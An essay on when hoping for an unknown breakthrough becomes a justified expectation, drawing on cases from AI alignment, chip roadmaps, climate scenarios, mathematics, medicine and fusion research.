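In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, each ticket has one chance in 13,983,816 of winning the jackpot. A ticket holder may hope to win but cannot reasonably expect to, because the odds are tiny and skill will not improve them. Even someone with a hundred different tickets would have only about one chance in 140,000.

Nobody knows the odds of an unidentified breakthrough in this way, and they may be high or low. Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether a problem is fairly easy, with an 80% chance of a solution in any ten years of work, or very hard, with a 5% chance. If both seem equally likely, the forecaster's credence in a solution within ten years is:

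0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%

This credence should change as evidence comes in. If ten years pass without a solution, the problem is probably one of the hard ones, and the chance of a solution in the next ten years falls to about 18%. A partial success during that time would have raised the chance. A lottery player, by contrast, learns nothing about the winning numbers until the draw.

More researchers and better instruments make a breakthrough more likely, if a solution exists. A forecast of a breakthrough is therefore partly a forecast of how hard people will try, and the forecaster may be one of those people.

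A forecaster can expect some drug or other to work without knowing which, just as a newspaper editor can expect a lottery winner without knowing who it will be. If players buy 30 million tickets with randomly chosen numbers, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of them wins the jackpot. Unlike a lottery, however, which always has a winning combination, a research problem may have no solution.

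A hope for a breakthrough becomes an expectation when the evidence, rather than the wish, justifies enough confidence for the claim being made. A forecaster who says a breakthrough *will* happen should give it a probability well above 50% before other people risk their savings or health on it. Someone who gives a cure a 30% chance has made a good forecast but does not expect the cure.

The evidence has to bear on whether a solution exists and whether somebody will find it in time. Partial successes, the record of similar problems and proof that the result is physically possible can all count. The importance of the goal counts only if it attracts money and researchers. A rough check is to ask what someone with nothing at stake would conclude from the same evidence. If a patient gives a drug an 80% chance of working and a disinterested chemist who has read the same trial results gives it 20%,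 the patient's hope probably accounts for much of the gap.

### Yudkowsky's "miracle"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In September 2021 he took questions in an online chat about *AI alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. When asked what researchers should work on, he replied that the situation looked incredibly grim and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said they could hope for "a miracle that violates some aspect of my background model" and try to prepare for it without knowing what it would be.

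Yudkowsky hoped for this surprise without expecting it, but he still wanted to prepare for it by assembling a sizeable team of trustworthy people who could run machine learning projects without publishing the results. He thought researchers would plausibly need such a team to exploit almost any good luck, so it made sense to build one before anyone knew what form the luck would take. He also warned that researchers would need time to turn a miracle into a safe system, and that they would have less time if others could copy their work.

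The word "miracle" caused confusion. A colleague of Yudkowsky's later explained that it meant a surprise that broke his model in a good direction, not an event of negligible probability. A commenter then pointed out that an event can be surprising without showing that a model is wrong. Buying a lottery ticket and winning a million dollars is surprising, but it fits what people believe about lotteries. If someone wins without buying a ticket, their model of how lotteries work must be wrong.

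The same commenter observed that models of lotteries are so well tested that the chance of winning without a ticket is negligible. Models of how AI will develop are much weaker, so people should expect some of them to fail, for better or worse. Another critic objected to the word "miracle" for this reason, arguing that nobody has a model of AI's future solid enough to call its failure a miracle. The critic preferred "reasons for hope".

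The critics are right about the word, but an unreliable model is only a weak reason for optimism. Yudkowsky himself later remarked that when engineers are fundamentally wrong about rocketry, their first rocket usually explodes earlier than they feared, rather than flying exactly where they wanted on half the fuel. If a forecaster sees a 40% chance of a serious error in their model, and thinks one such error in ten would make the problem much easier, they should put the chance of an error that helpful at only 4%.

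A plan that needs several breakthroughs is even less likely to work, because their probabilities multiply. If it needs three independent breakthroughs, each with a 20% chance, it has only a 0.8% chance of working. If the planners can arrange for any one of the three to be enough, the chance rises to about 49%.

People can end up with the 0.8% plan without multiplying the probabilities. They accept one convenient assumption because the situation looks hopeless without it. They then think about the next difficulty as if the first were gone, and a second assumption seems worth making if it would solve the whole problem. A commenter on a later essay by Yudkowsky called this a bad strategy and recommended looking for work that would help in many different scenarios or, failing that, relying on only one surprise, and an unusually likely one.

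### Climate targets and unfinished technology

Climate policy also counts on technologies that are not yet available. The International Energy Agency's *Net Zero by 2050*, published in May 2021, sets out a path to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions from the world's energy system by 2050. Most of the cuts up to 2030 come from technologies already on the market, but almost half of those in 2050 come from technologies that were still at the prototype or demonstration stage in 2021. MIT Technology Review (2021) described them as technologies that "barely exist or are far too expensive today".

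When the IEA revised the path in 2023, the share had fallen to around 35%. The IEA credited rapid progress, including the first announced commercial launch of sodium-ion batteries. A new scenario can also lower the share by using existing technologies more, so maturing inventions may not explain all of the fall.

These technologies are immature, but most of them have been identified. In 2021 the agency named advanced batteries, hydrogen electrolysers (machines that split water to make hydrogen) and direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Engineers know how each of them works and have built examples. They don't know whether they can make them cheap and reliable enough, and build enough of them, in time. Progress on known technologies can also be tracked. In a review covering 2025, the IEA counted 50 cases in which an emerging energy technology had moved up the agency's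 readiness scale, which it couldn't do for an idea that no one has had.

Still, a technology that has been identified may not arrive. The 2021 path required clean energy technologies to go from first prototype to market 20% faster on average than the quickest energy technologies of the past, according to the IEA. Carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide and stores or uses it, has disappointed. Hauber (2026) reports that the agency has reduced carbon capture's role over several years, to less than 5% of the effort to offset emissions by 2050, after developers delayed or cancelled many projects. An immature technology can also depend on an unidentified breakthrough, for instance if a machine will become affordable only with a material that nobody has discovered.

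The IEA's *Context and scenario design* states that none of the agency's scenarios are forecasts and that the net-zero scenario works towards a defined outcome. In Cohen's terms, the modellers accept that the world will reach net zero by 2050 and then work out what would have to be true for that to happen. The scenario is not evidence that the technologies will be ready, because it assumes they will be.

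The path has since come to rely more heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air. In 2025 the IEA accepted in *Acting now to limit overshoot* that warming would exceed 1.5 °C, the limit governments agreed to aim for in Paris in 2015. In its *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)*, updated again in 2026, temperatures fall back below that limit by 2100 only if people remove carbon dioxide with technologies still unproven at large scale.

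A government can sensibly fund research into carbon removal even if it thinks success is unlikely, but it needs much stronger evidence to let emissions rise in the expectation that the technology will remove the carbon dioxide later. In its 2023 report, the IEA examined a case in which governments delay cutting emissions. People would then have to remove nearly 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the second half of the century, and if the technology could not remove that much, they could not bring warming back down to 1.5 °C.

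### Preparing for what may not happen

Preparing for a danger requires a much lower probability than forecasting it. A homeowner who says "my house will burn down" should think a fire more likely than not. The same homeowner can have good reason to buy a smoke alarm when the chance of a fire is a fraction of 1%. For someone who wants to keep their average losses as low as possible, preparation is worth its cost when:

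probability of the danger × loss × share of the loss that preparation prevents > cost of preparing

If a fire would cost £300,000 and £300 of precautions would prevent half of that loss, the precautions pay for themselves when the probability of a fire is above 0.2%. A fire is as likely as not only when its probability is 50%, which is 250 times as high.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this point in an online exchange about how soon a new AI paradigm could lead to AGI. He started from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists makes it worth living as a believer. Byrnes uses the name for preparing against a risk merely because there is a slight chance that it will happen, which he thinks is foolish. He thinks it is much more foolish to refuse to prepare because there is a slight chance that the risk will *not* happen, like leaving a space heater beside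 the curtains because nobody can be sure that it will start a fire. He suggests that a 10% chance of a serious threat is enough to justify work on it, or even 1%, and in some circumstances less.

Someone can therefore doubt that anyone will find the missing ideas for AGI within ten years and still support preparing for them now. But the low threshold doesn't justify every precaution. People can imagine far more dangers than they can guard against, and when the supposed loss is enormous, a made-up probability can seem to justify almost any expense. They still need some evidence that the probability is 1% rather than one in a billion.

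It can also be reasonable to set a goal that one doesn't expect to reach. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, said in a 2024 interview that there was a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030. It is not clear whether he meant that people would have built AGI by then or only that they would know how. He thought researchers should strive for 2030 anyway, "knowing that we probably won't succeed, but you have to try". A distant deadline might lead them to put off the hardest questions, so an early one can be useful even if they miss it. It would be a mistake to cite 2030 as the year Sutton expected success, since his estimate implied a 75% chance of failure.

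## What evidence can support the expectation when the content is unknown?

A forecaster who expects a breakthrough, and isn't just preparing for one, needs evidence that doesn't depend on knowing how the solution will work. Forecasters have used examples from nature, long-running trends, discoveries that several people made independently, the growth of research, and partial solutions. Some of this evidence is about whether a solution exists, and some is about how soon people will find it.

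### Working examples in nature

An *existence proof* is an actual case showing that a result is physically possible. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds showed that something heavier than air could fly. The human brain is an existence proof for intelligence, since an organ of about 1.4 kilograms running on roughly 20 watts can do physics and write novels.

An existence proof helps a forecast by removing one way for it to fail. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a result is impossible, and a 50% chance that people will achieve it within fifty years if it is possible. The forecaster's probability of success within fifty years is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Seeing a working example raises it to 50%, but no higher, because the example doesn't show how quickly people will learn to copy it.

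Leonardo da Vinci, who was drawing flying machines by 1500, had the same proof from birds that flight was possible as the Wright brothers, who flew in 1903. Between those dates, engineers developed light petrol engines, and experimenters measured how air pushes on a wing. Anyone trying to predict when the first flight would happen would have learned more from engines than from birds.

Natural examples can also mislead people about the method. Many early inventors copied the flapping of wings, which aeroplanes do not use. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that someone with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy still couldn't simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together (quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*).

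An example proves only that what happened in it is possible. In 2019 Joseph Arboleda-Velasquez and colleagues described a Colombian woman with a mutation that usually causes memory problems by a person's mid-forties. She had none until her seventies, perhaps because she also carried two copies of a rare variant of another gene. Her case suggests that a human body can hold off Alzheimer's disease for decades. It doesn't show that a drug first taken at seventy could give the same protection, since the variant may have been protecting her from birth.

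Some people take the brain as evidence for a stronger conclusion, that engineers should produce intelligence much faster than evolution did because they can plan and evolution had no foresight. Evolution does put an upper limit on how much searching the problem requires, but that limit is hundreds of millions of years of animal life across a whole planet. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom also pointed out in 2012 that anyone who asks how often evolution produces intelligent beings must live somewhere it did, however rare that is. Human existence therefore can't show by itself that intelligence is easy to find.

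### Trends that outlast their methods

Moore's law began in 1965, when Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later changed the period to two years. Engineers kept the doubling going for decades by replacing one manufacturing method after another. Anyone who projected the trend forward was therefore expecting inventions that nobody had yet made.

The chip industry wrote such expectations down. For the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), 839 experts from Europe, Asia and the United States set out what chipmakers would need over the next fifteen years to stay on Moore's law. They coloured each number in their tables:

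- White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were already refining it.
- Yellow meant that they knew of a solution.
- Red meant that nobody knew a solution that factories could use.

The experts further divided the red numbers into those they expected the industry to reach eventually, perhaps late, and those they expected it never to reach. They had little confidence in any proposed method for reaching the first group. They thought the second group would never be reached because engineers would find a way round the problem or progress would stop. Kahng (2002), a chip designer who worked on the roadmap, also defined a red entry as something that requires billions of dollars of research.

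In 1999 the chip industry warned of a "Red Brick Wall" that could block Moore's law by 2005. By 2001 experts thought chipmakers might hit it as early as 2003. Part of the problem was a layer of insulation inside each transistor, the tiny switch used to build chips. By 2003 this insulation was only about 1.2 nanometres thick, or three to four layers of atoms. Keast (2006), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reported that manufacturers had stopped thinning it because too much current would leak through a thinner layer.

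The 2001 experts thought chipmakers might need a different insulator by around 2005. Researchers were already testing several materials, and Intel launched chips with a new insulator in 2007. In the meantime, engineers improved transistors by stretching or squeezing the silicon so current flowed more easily. Kuhn (2009), an Intel engineer, joked that nobody had noticed when the classical way of shrinking transistors ended several years earlier.

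The LessWrong user sebnickel reviewed this history in *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* and concluded that the insulation problem was very easy to foresee. Finding out which solution would work took a lot of tinkering with unpredictable results. A forecaster in 2001 could reasonably have expected some new insulator without knowing which one.

Other forecasts in the 2001 roadmap did much worse:

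| What the experts forecast | Date in the 2001 roadmap | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips with a half-pitch (half the spacing between neighbouring lines) of 22 nanometres | 2016 | Samsung began mass-producing what it called 20-nanometre memory in 2014 |
| Transistors with a new shape, such as two gates | About 2007 | Intel began selling chips with three-sided gates in 2012 |
| Transistor gates 9 nanometres long | 2016 | Gates on leading chips were still about twice that length |
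| Silicon wafers 450 millimetres across | 2013 | Manufacturers stayed with 300 millimetres |
| Processors running at 28.8 gigahertz | 2016 | The fastest ran at roughly 5 gigahertz |

The speed forecast assumed growth of about 21% a year. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003) kept almost the same rate and forecast 53.2 gigahertz for 2018. But by 2006 processor speeds had stalled below 4 gigahertz, for the first time in 35 years according to Keast. The 2007 roadmap cut the expected growth to about 8% a year, and later editions cut it again.

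Heat was the main reason. In 1974, the IBM engineer Robert Dennard showed that shrinking a transistor and lowering its voltage in proportion would make it switch faster while keeping the chip's power per unit of area the same. But at very low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, so engineers eventually couldn't lower the voltage much further, and running chips faster made them too hot. Dennard had mentioned the leakage in his original paper, but sebnickel was surprised to find that the experts didn't add the limit on heat to their reasons for slower growth until 2007.

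In their defence, the experts wrote in 2003 that red numbers were warnings rather than targets, and that treating every number in the tables as certain to come true would be a serious mistake. The roadmap was also partly a plan. Its readers used it to decide where to spend research money, and rival firms tried to reach its targets early, so it probably helped Moore's law to continue. A forecaster can't assume that a field without this kind of coordination will follow its trends as closely.

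When sebnickel asked Dennard whether the speed forecasts had been wishful thinking, Dennard replied that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game". But in 2001, chip density and processor speed had both been rising for about three decades, so a forecaster could not have told which trend would last from how long each had run. Asking what each trend depended on, as Popper advised, would have helped. Engineers had several ways to fit more components on a chip, but every way of making a processor run faster produced heat.

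### Kurzweil's law and Allen's brake

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that whenever one computing technology neared its limits, another took over. He counted five technologies that had made calculation cheaper, starting with mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and said Moore's law describes only the fifth. He called the pattern the law of accelerating returns and used it to predict that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045.

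Kurzweil argues that people can expect the next paradigm without knowing what it is. His five technologies give only four changes from one to the next, though, and he chose the series after it had succeeded. A trend also looks more durable when its measure is broad enough to keep improving after a narrower one stalls. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Kurzweil as saying that chip speed and cost-effectiveness grow exponentially. Processor speed stalled a few years after he wrote this, but the cost of computing kept falling.

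Allen and Greaves challenged the prediction in their 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To write that software, they argued, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science. They expected a "complexity brake" instead, because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more variation they find left to explain. They also argued that major conceptual breakthroughs do not arrive on schedule.

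In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's later book. He also argued that the overall trend in technology is regular even though individual projects are unpredictable, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas very accurately but not the path of a single molecule. He answered the point about software with an example in which better algorithms had contributed far more than faster processors.

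The comparison with a gas fits incremental work, such as cutting the cost of computing. It doesn't fit a problem that depends on one insight, because predicting that insight is like predicting where a particular molecule will be. The dispute therefore depends partly on how many different ideas would work. If hundreds would, the failures and successes may average out.

Since 2011, researchers have built powerful LLMs without a detailed understanding of the brain, so Allen and Greaves seem to have been too pessimistic about building AI from scratch. This progress doesn't confirm Kurzweil's law, since a field can advance quickly without following an exponential curve towards a known date.

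### Discoveries that several people made

Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone only hours before Elisha Gray in February 1876. If Bell had fallen ill that winter, people would probably still have had telephones soon. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases of independent invention or discovery. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place, although nobody can know them in advance.

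The sociologist Robert Merton collected 261 cases of multiple discovery, in which researchers independently discover the same thing. He noticed that scholars had repeatedly discovered this pattern themselves. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. A forecaster can look for both conditions without knowing what the discovery will be.

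Studies of important inventions support Merton. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, by the writer Brian Potter, examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that multiple invention was extremely common. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley says surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams independently invented almost all of them, and that the exceptions were often accidents.

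But these lists contain only successes, so problems that nobody solved never appear on them. Ogburn and Thomas's cases show that when someone made a discovery, others were often close behind, but not that people usually find what they are looking for.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared potential discoveries to 1,000 apples, with 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one at random. The number of hands landing on an apple follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. About 184 apples get two hands and 61 get three. Merton's data were very close, with 179 discoveries made twice and 51 made three times. The model also gives an estimate of how many discoveries are missed. About 368 apples get no hand, because the chance of everyone missing a given apple is about e⁻¹, or 37%. Kelly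 (2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton later found a similar pattern in a larger collection.

If the model is right, researchers miss many discoveries that are within reach. But the model leaves out discoveries beyond anyone's reach, and a forecaster often can't tell whether the solution to an unsolved problem is one of those.

Modern data also show that duplication is rare for ordinary research. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, found that other researchers independently duplicate perhaps 2–3% of academic papers. In structural biology, which has unusually complete records, more than one team had independently worked out the structure of 2.9% of the proteins. If the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is 54%. Clancy suggests that the yearly chance might be 10% for important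 ideas, which would lower the chance of a twenty-year gap to 12%.

Important ideas attract more competitors, but only if researchers can see their importance beforehand. Researchers know that a drug for Alzheimer's would be valuable, so many of them are looking for one. But the key step might come from an obscure study of something else, which few others would have attempted if the original researcher had given up.

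Even a discovery within reach can take a long time. (Roughly) Daily, quoting Potter on the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, reports that its technical and scientific ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes saw how to combine them. Someone who correctly judged the maser to be possible before Townes was a student could still have waited decades for it.

### The number of people looking

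If the number of researchers working on a problem doubles every ten years, they will do as much work in the next decade as everyone did in all previous decades. Fifty years of failure would then be less discouraging than it sounds, because most of the work would be recent.

The extra effort helps less if discoveries are also becoming harder. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the rate of progress in several fields by the number of researchers, adjusting for what researchers cost. Chipmakers kept doubling the density of chips about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort every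 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

Moore's law lasted in part because firms kept spending more on it. A forecaster who extends such a trend also assumes that funding will keep growing. If funding rises by 10% a year while productivity falls by 7%, progress speeds up by about 2% a year, but if funding stops growing, progress slows by 7% a year.

One objection is that Bloom and colleagues treated each doubling as the same amount of progress, although the latest doubling added far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971 did. Measured by transistors added per researcher, researchers have become more productive. The better measure for a forecast is the one that matches the goal. If a technology becomes useful only when it is a hundred times cheaper, that measure is the number of doublings.

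Teresa Fort and colleagues gave another reply in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They followed American firms' patents over 45 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality ones. They suggested that other causes explained the weak growth of firms' output. However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms may file more of them for legal reasons.

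Neither study measures the chance of an unidentified breakthrough. Bloom and colleagues mostly measured steady improvement in established fields, but a new paradigm might give researchers new easy problems to solve. Adding researchers also helps less when they all try the same approach, because a hundred teams testing versions of one idea may learn only that it fails.

### Partial solutions

Researchers often have something that almost works. When a problem moved from red to yellow on the chip roadmap, engineers had learned that at least one solution could reach a factory. Forecasts can become much more reliable after that point. The chip industry's newer roadmap, IRDS (2022), stated that the move from flat to three-dimensional devices was progressing as the experts had predicted in 2013, when manufacturers were already selling some three-dimensional devices.

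Several partial solutions are better than one, provided they can fail for different reasons. Suppose researchers have five candidates, each with a 20% chance of working. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Now suppose all five depend on the same theory of the disease, which has a 50% chance of being right. If the theory is right, each candidate has a 40% chance of working. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 46%.

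Progress on a measurement can also be much greater than progress towards the goal. Many Alzheimer's researchers have tried to remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, Christopher van Dyck and colleagues (2023) found that the drug lecanemab cleared much of the amyloid, but patients on the drug still declined, 27% more slowly than those on a placebo over 18 months. Someone tracking only amyloid would have overestimated how much the drug helped patients.

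A measurement is most useful for predicting when a breakthrough will come if the goal is to reach a certain value on it. For example, engineers who need a battery to store twice as much energy per kilogram know how far they have to go, but engineers who need a machine to understand what it reads may disagree about whether a higher test score has brought them any closer.

### Whether, and when

A forecaster can reasonably expect a breakthrough eventually if there is good reason to think it possible, people keep searching for it, and they have several partial solutions that don't all have the same weakness. By the late 1890s, human flight met these conditions. Birds flew, Otto Lilienthal had made many glider flights, and engines were getting lighter. A careful observer could have expected an aeroplane eventually but would have struggled to say whether it would arrive in 1905 or 1925.

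To justify a date, a forecaster also needs a way to measure how much progress is still needed and a reason to think that the pace will continue. The chip experts had both for the insulating layer in 2001. They knew roughly when it would become too thin, they had materials to test, and the industry had a strong reason to pay for the work. Their date of around 2005 was about two years too early for Intel's chips. For processor speed, they had a long, precise trend but no way to deal with the heat, and their date was worthless.

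Some combinations of evidence are too weak to support the expectation. People knew from birds that flight was possible, and they badly wanted to fly, but they waited centuries to do it. A list of past breakthroughs adds little support if it omits the failures, as does a large budget if everyone is testing the same doubtful idea.

The evidence supports expecting better drugs for Alzheimer's disease, because one class already slows the decline and many researchers are working on others. The support for expecting a drug that halts the disease is weaker, because nobody knows whether slowing the decline by 27% is a step towards halting it or close to the most this approach can do, and there is no evidence for choosing 2040 in particular as the date.

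## How have forecasts that waited on undiscovered solutions turned out?

Forecasters have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic about unidentified breakthroughs. Eminent physicists dismissed the idea of releasing atomic energy only a few years before others did it, while fusion researchers have been expecting fusion power stations since the 1950s.

### Atomic energy

By 1930 physicists had known for almost thirty years that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy, but nobody knew how to release it on a useful scale. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released many times the energy of the proton that caused it. But almost all the protons missed, so the machine used far more energy than it produced.

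On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that this was a very poor way of producing energy. *The Times* reported the next morning that he had also said anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Other newspapers worded the remark differently, so it is unclear whether he meant every possible method or only those he knew.

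Two other physicists were sceptical. Robert Millikan wrote in *Scribner's Magazine* in 1930 that there was very probably no appreciable amount of atomic energy for people to tap. A blunter version attributed to him, that there was no likelihood of man ever tapping the power of the atom, appears in collections of failed predictions, dated 1923 in some and 1928 in others. In December 1934 Albert Einstein told reporters in Pittsburgh that splitting atoms by bombardment was like shooting at birds in the dark in a place with few birds. A more sweeping remark attributed to him, that there was not the slightest indication that anyone would ever obtain nuclear energy, is usually dated 1932 and has no good source.

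In London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech and was annoyed. He later recalled thinking of a way round the problem while crossing Southampton Row that September. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, those could split two more nuclei, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, the reaction would have reached about as many atoms as half a kilogram of uranium contains.

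Szilard did not know which element would behave like this. He applied for a patent in 1934 and tested several candidates without success. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, to suggest withdrawing it. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up evidence that neutrons split uranium. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, and a Soviet power station was supplying electricity to a grid by 1954.

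Rutherford was right about the method he had, since no power station has ever run by firing protons at lithium. If he meant his remark to cover all methods, he inferred too much from the failings of one. Szilard had good reason to think another method might exist, but even he was ready to give up his patent about a month before he heard of Hahn and Strassmann's discovery.

### Hilbert's three problems

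Around 1920 David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of his day, lectured in Göttingen on three unsolved problems. Carl Ludwig Siegel, a younger mathematician who was there, later described how soon Hilbert expected a proof of each one.

| Problem | What Hilbert expected | Year of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed | He might live to see a proof | 2026 |
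| Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2 | The youngest people in the room might live to see one | 1994 |
| That 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients | Nobody in the room would live to see one | 1930 |

The order was the reverse of the one Hilbert predicted. The problem about 2 to the power √2 was solved in 1930, 13 years before he died. He was nearly right about Fermat's Last Theorem, although a student of 20 at the lecture would have been 94 when Andrew Wiles finished the proof.

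Hilbert had misjudged the third problem before. In 1900 he included a general version of it in his list of problems for the new century and called it "very difficult", as Scientific American recounts, but Aleksandr Gelfond had solved it by 1934. The same list included the question of how to pack spheres as tightly as possible. That question looked much more straightforward, but Thomas Hales did not announce a proof until 1998.

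The Riemann hypothesis was not proved until November 2026, and even that autumn hardly anyone expected a proof soon. The hypothesis says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function, the points where its value is zero, lie on a single line. In August, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had tried and failed to prove it. During the attempt, Claude had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stated that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. That was fair, because even a proof for 99% of the zeros would leave the hypothesis open.

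On 6 October the AI company OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. About ten days later Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said that the full hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050" for a solution. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* adds that Tao expected people and machines to solve it together, using new kinds of AI and mathematics.

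Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematics library certified the proof the next day in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints in full. Alpöge had reached the result late on 15 November, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), about a month after Tao's remark.

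Tao may still have been right about what kind of idea was missing. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Alpöge wrote that he had been trying to combine two quite different ideas when Claude began to outpace him. But even if Tao was right about the kind of idea needed, he could not tell from that how soon a person or an AI would find it.

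### Cancer and AIDS

In December 1969 campaigners took out a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who said that a cure was very close and that the country lacked only the will, the money and the kind of planning that had put people on the Moon. The campaigners proposed conquering cancer by 1976, the bicentennial of American independence. In December 1971 Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which greatly expanded research.

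Farber had some evidence. In the 1940s he had produced the first temporary remissions in children with leukaemia, and by the late 1960s doctors were curing some children with drug combinations. But Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, objected that an all-out effort then would be like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, Farber thought the problem needed mostly grind, while Spiegelman thought it needed insight.

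Later events supported Spiegelman. In 1976, the year of the campaigners' deadline, Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and colleagues reported that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene. Their finding helped show that cancer often begins with damage to a cell's own genes, which researchers had not understood when the Act passed. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third because fewer people smoke, doctors find tumours earlier and treatments have improved. Doctors now cure most children with the most common childhood leukaemia and most men with testicular cancer, but nobody has found the single cure that the advertisement seemed to promise.

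On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, a virus now called HIV. She said the government hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in approximately two years". The first American trial began in 1987, about a year later than she forecast, though people often retell her forecast as a promise of a finished vaccine by 1986. No HIV vaccine has worked well enough to be licensed. In 2009 the most encouraging large trial, with more than 16,000 participants in Thailand, found 31% fewer infections among vaccinated people, but several later trials failed.

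In 1984, the record of earlier vaccines made an HIV vaccine look achievable. Scientists had made vaccines against smallpox, polio, measles and, only three years earlier, hepatitis B. But most people who catch those viruses recover, which shows that the human immune system can defeat them, while almost nobody clears HIV without treatment. HIV vaccine researchers therefore lacked proof that the immune system could defeat the virus, which they had had for most earlier diseases, and the record of past successes obscured this difference.

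Other researchers found a different way to prevent HIV infection. In a 2024 trial of lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, none of the 2,134 young women who received the drug caught HIV. Heckler described the breakthrough by its function, but still too narrowly. A forecast in 1984 that an injection would one day prevent nearly all HIV infections in the people who received it would have come true, but the forecast of a vaccine has not.

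### Fusion power

At a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that "a method will be found" for releasing fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. His forecast relied on an unidentified breakthrough. The hydrogen bomb had shown that people could release fusion energy, but nobody knew how to hold a gas at tens of millions of degrees for long enough to control the release.

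In January 1958 Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research centre, announced that he was 90% certain a machine called ZETA had produced fusion. He thought commercial power might take another twenty years. By May his scientists had found that the particles they had detected came from another process.

Researchers did find a better method. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that a ring-shaped device called a *tokamak* had produced much hotter and longer-lasting plasmas, the electrically charged gases in which fusion occurs. The next year a British team took its own instruments to Moscow and confirmed the temperatures. Bhabha was arguably right if he meant only a method of producing some controlled fusion, but he was wrong by at least fifty years if he meant a useful source of energy.

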